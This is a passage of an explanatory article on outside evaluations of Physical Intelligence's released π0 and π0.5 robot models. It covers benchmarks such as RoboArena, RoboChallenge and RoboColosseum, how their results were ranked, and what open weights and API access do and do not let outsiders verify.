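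The altered benchmarks can be hard to interpret too. *RageVLA* (2026) points out that LIBERO-PRO contains two tests of object position, only one of which counts towards its leaderboard. *ΔWAM* lists two results for π0 on LIBERO-Plus. When the camera was changed, the model succeeded 13.8% of the time in one and 61.0% in a rerun.

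## What outsiders found with the released weights

Physical Intelligence (2025) published the code and weights of π0 on 4 February 2025 in a public repository called *openpi*, and released π0.5 that September, according to the repository's update list. The repository holds base models, which the company expects users to fine-tune on their own data, and checkpoints, which are saved versions it has already fine-tuned for common research robots. One set of checkpoints runs on the DROID platform, a single-arm robot made by Franka that many universities own. The company had built π0 for its own robots and warned that the model "may or may not work for you" on others.

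The repository doesn't include Physical Intelligence's newer models. It lists only π0, π0.5 and π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that produces movements as a sequence of discrete tokens, as a language model does with text. *OpenPIE-0.6*, an independent reimplementation of π0.6, describes the original as closed. Physical Intelligence trained the base models on more than 10,000 hours of robot data, partly from seven of its own types of robot, and the release doesn't include those recordings. Outsiders can roughly repeat one late stage of the training, because the DROID recordings are public and the company has published approximate instructions for fine-tuning on them.

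Since October 2026, developers have also been able to use the company's latest models through an API, a service that a customer's software calls over the internet. They can upload recordings, fine-tune the models on the company's servers and run the result on their own robots. They don't receive the weights, and they have to join a waitlist.

### Out of the box on a Franka arm

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab ran the DROID checkpoint of π0-FAST through more than 300 trials in a kitchen for *Evaluating π0 in the Wild* (2025). They improvised tasks, moved the cameras and looked for odd cases. They call this "vibe-checking" and don't present it as a rigorous benchmark. The model needed no camera calibration or tuning for the room.

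Average task progress was 42.3%. Success rates were lower, at 24% for picking up and placing objects, 28.5% for drawers, doors and lids, and 19.4% for folding fabric. The robot made only 8% progress with coffee machines. Some of the category figures look unreliable, since the page gives exactly the same progress and success rate for handling groceries as for interacting with people.

The wording of an instruction could determine whether the robot succeeded. When told to "close the toilet", it wandered about and never closed the toy toilet in front of it, but it succeeded every time when told to "close the white lid of the toilet". When the researchers typed random letters, it picked up marker pens, which make up about a sixth of the objects in the DROID data.

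The robot also failed more often when a camera was covered. It put a pink object into a bowl in all four trials with both cameras clear, but in only two of four when someone covered the side camera partway through. With the wrist camera covered, it froze in all four. Four trials are very few, but a split between four successes and none would happen by chance alone only about once in 35 times.

The robot also froze when nothing was in its way, for example with its gripper already on a drawer handle. GRASP Lab traces this to the model's lack of memory. The model chooses each movement from the current images alone, and in the training recordings a robot holding a handle is mostly standing still. Staying still is therefore the most likely choice, and because the images then don't change, it remains the most likely choice at the next step. Physical Intelligence staff suggested adding some randomness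 so that the model occasionally picks a less likely movement and starts to pull. In September 2025 the company also added an improved filter for idle moments to its DROID training code.

The lab reported many failures, although it had ties to Physical Intelligence. Wang, Leonard and colleagues describe themselves as early testers in *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*, a poster on the same trials. Three of the five researchers had helped to make demo videos for the π0 release, and Karl Pertsch of Physical Intelligence commented on a draft.

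A larger study replaced improvisation by one lab with blinded pairwise comparisons at seven universities. In Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues' *RoboArena* (2025), an evaluator chose any task and scene, ran two policies one after the other from closely matched starting positions, and said which did better without knowing which was which. The team collected 612 comparisons of seven policies. A standard way to turn such verdicts into a ranking, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each policy an ability $\theta$ and sets the chance that A beats B at

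$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

Two policies of equal ability each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison, and an ability gap of 1 gives the better policy a 73% chance. The team added terms for task difficulty because two policies both failing at a very hard task is little evidence of which is better.

To check the method, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The ranking from pairwise comparisons matched the ranking from this full set of trials better than a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks did. That test came from Physical Intelligence's paper on π0-FAST, so the result is a reason to be careful with rankings from the company's fixed task suites.

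The DROID version of π0-FAST was the strongest policy. However, all seven policies started from either π0 or PaliGemma, the Google model on which π0 is based, so it had outperformed only closely related models. Among the researchers, Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine had co-founded Physical Intelligence and Pertsch worked there, though the paper lists all three only under their universities. At least ten of the authors had supplied demo videos for the π0 release. Blinding makes it hard for an evaluator to favour a policy, but it doesn't affect which policies are compared.

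### Thirty tasks around a table

*RoboChallenge* (Yakefu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuned models on 30 tasks across four types of robot, with ten trials per task for each model. The team came from the robotics company Dexmal and the AI platform Hugging Face. With a separate version of π0.5 for each task, the robots succeeded in 131 of 300 trials, or 43.7%. (A ranking in the same paper gives 42.67%, a difference of three trials.) The success rate was 28.3% with π0 and 11.7% with Microsoft's CogACT.

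Success rates varied widely by task. π0.5 stacked three bowls in all ten trials but never watered a potted plant, although it completed about a third of that task's scored steps. Across all models, success was lowest, averaging 5%, on tasks in which the same image can appear at different stages. That fits the Pennsylvania lab's explanation, since a policy without memory can't distinguish the way to the plant from the way back.

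College volunteers also trained π0.5 on many tasks at once, with one model per type of robot, and its success rate fell to 17.7%. Its successes at putting shoes on a rack fell from nine in ten to none. Sharing a model among tasks may not be the only cause, because these models learned from about 50 demonstrations per task, while the single-task models had up to 1,000.

Yakefu and colleagues also measured how much results depend on the tester. People who had built a model got better results with it than other testers did. They noticed where the policy tended to succeed and put the objects there in later trials, though the placements looked random. The team therefore had the benchmark's testers match each scene to a stored image, as Toyota's team did, and published recordings of the trials.

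### After 100 demonstrations, and without any

The largest outside test so far, reported in *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ran for 41 days in September and October 2026. It compared π0.5 with four VLAs from other developers, including Nvidia's GR00T N1.7 and the Allen Institute for AI's MolmoAct2. The test used up to 30 full-time operators and four kinds of robot: the low-cost SO-101 arm, the Franka arm, the two-armed Bimanual-YAM and the Unitree G1 humanoid.

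In the study's Fine-tune Track, every model learned each task from the same 100 demonstrations and was then tested on it 25 times. Each robot had five tasks, so each success rate in the table is based on 125 trials.

| Robot | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 | 77.6% | 82.4% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka | 84.0% | 42.4% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
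| Bimanual-YAM | 93.6% | 20.0% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Unitree G1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

π0.5 won clearly on the Franka arm and the two-armed robot. GR00T's lead on the SO-101 is six trials out of 125, which is within the margin of error. On the humanoid, where the tasks combined walking with handling objects, no policy completed anything, and π0.5 came fourth in task progress.

The other part, the Open Track, tested the models without first training them for the task. Operators at 124 sites, including offices, homes, food courts and factories, made up tasks with whatever objects were at hand. They made 5,699 comparisons, each time running two systems in turn without knowing which was which. No system succeeded in more than 13% of its trials in any of the six task categories, which ranged from picking and placing to using tools.

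The 84% shows how well a model learns a short, fixed job, while the 13% shows how rarely today's models manage a new job unaided. On the Franka arm, the team recorded its demonstrations and ran its tests with the same robot in the same office in Shenzhen. After 100 demonstrations of an operator closing a laptop there, π0.5 closed the lid completely in 17 of 25 trials and almost completely in the other eight. That doesn't show that it could do the same job in another office. In the Open Track, the robot might face an unfamiliar object in a food court, with no demonstration to learn from.

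The Open Track figure also depends on how difficult the operators' tasks were. The systems succeeded 30.7% of the time on tasks the operators rated 1 to 4 out of 10 for difficulty, and 0.4% of the time on tasks rated 9 or 10. The figure doesn't contradict Physical Intelligence's results in unfamiliar homes, because there the company scored task progress on four chores that were in the training data.

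Three general AI models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, also took part in the Open Track. None was fine-tuned for the robots. Each model received camera images, output a target position for the arm, and received new images once the arm got there, with at most 30 such calls per trial. In 901 comparisons with a VLA, the general model made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, with 242 ties. Models specialised in robots therefore had no clear advantage over general ones on unfamiliar tasks.

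### Why the rankings changed

On the Franka arm, π0.5 ranked last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first after fine-tuning. On the two-armed robot, it rose from fourth to first. One reason is that Nguyen and colleagues used different versions of the model. They fine-tuned the base π0.5, but in the Open Track they used versions trained on a larger dataset for each robot, so the rank there also depends on how well that dataset suited the model. The tasks and ranking measures differed too.

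Results also depended heavily on the task. On the Franka arm, LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in every trial but never put a marker in a pen holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but succeeded with the marker 88% of the time. With only five tasks per robot, swapping one or two could change the models' ranking. Training settings may also have affected the results. GR00T did best on the SO-101, the only robot for which the team left part of that model unchanged during fine-tuning.

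Chance can't be ruled out either. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.24 across the four robots, and four random orderings would average 0.25. A model's rank on one robot and its tasks therefore did not predict its rank on another, but the study can't separate the effect of the robot from that of the tasks.

The team had a stake in the outcome. At least five of its members, including the corresponding author Jiafei Duan, also worked on MolmoAct2, and one of them, Dieter Fox, worked on an earlier version of GR00T. In the Open Track, MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated score of the five VLAs in every task category. The operators were blinded, but the extra training data for two of the robots came from the MolmoAct2 project and may have suited MolmoAct2 best. π0.5's wins in the fine-tuning tests are more convincing because they went against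 the team's interest.

### What open weights settle

The released weights best address the complaint that demos lack comparisons with competitors' models, since outsiders have now compared π0.5 with other developers' policies after training them on identical demonstrations. In the outsiders' own trials, there is also much less reason to worry about hidden operators and selected takes, because the testers start the policy themselves and can count every attempt.

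The released weights don't let anyone check the company's published scores. Suppose a lab downloads π0.5, has it put dishes in a sink and gets half the task progress that the company reported. The company may have scored generously, but the lab may also have used a different arm, placed a camera badly or made a mistake in fine-tuning. In an early attempt by Nguyen and colleagues to fine-tune GR00T, for example, unsuitable settings left the model predicting the same movement every time. To find the cause of the gap, the lab would need the company's robots, the exact fine-tuned version and the mock kitchens. It would also be limited by openpi, which supports only the part of π0.5 that generates movements by flow matching.

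The weights also do little to settle the dispute over the air fryer. Nobody can recover a list of training recordings from a model's parameters, so outsiders can't establish which tasks were new to it. They also can't learn from the weights how many takes preceded a published video. The company made its strongest claims about reliability and new skills with π*0.6 and π0.7, which are not available for download.

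A defender of openness could reply that finding out whether a company's model is useful to others matters more than reproducing its score. GRASP Lab points out that until recently nobody could download another team's controller, load it onto their own robot and expect it to do even simple things. It therefore considers a success rate of 20% to 50% on simple tasks a major leap. Releasing the weights also let outsiders look for faults, and they documented the freezing, the dependence on the wrist camera and the collapse on LIBERO-PRO.

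This reply is convincing for π0 and π0.5, because a buyer with a Franka arm learns more from 125 outside trials on that arm than from an exact copy of the company's kitchen test. It gives only indirect support for π0.7. An earlier model held up in a rival's test, which is a reason to take the company's reports seriously, but π0.7's main advance is supposed to be in handling new tasks, and π0.5 did badly on those in the Open Track.

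### What API access adds

A lab with API access could help fill this gap by uploading 100 demonstrations, fine-tuning the company's latest model and comparing it with the downloaded π0.5 on the same robot, with an operator who doesn't know which model is running. Nguyen and colleagues have already tested three closed models through their developers' APIs. Atreya and colleagues designed RoboArena so that developers can run a policy on their own servers and keep the weights private, so Physical Intelligence could enter π0.7 in a blinded comparison without releasing the weights.

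Such a test would have weaknesses that a test of downloaded weights doesn't. Physical Intelligence plans to keep updating the models behind the API, so a lab that repeats its test six months later may be testing a different model. The lab would also need the company to grant it access under terms that allow it to publish a bad result, and it would have to trust that the company is running the model it names. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge this last problem in their own benchmark, where participants run their models remotely and the organisers can't verify which model is controlling the robot, or even whether a person is.
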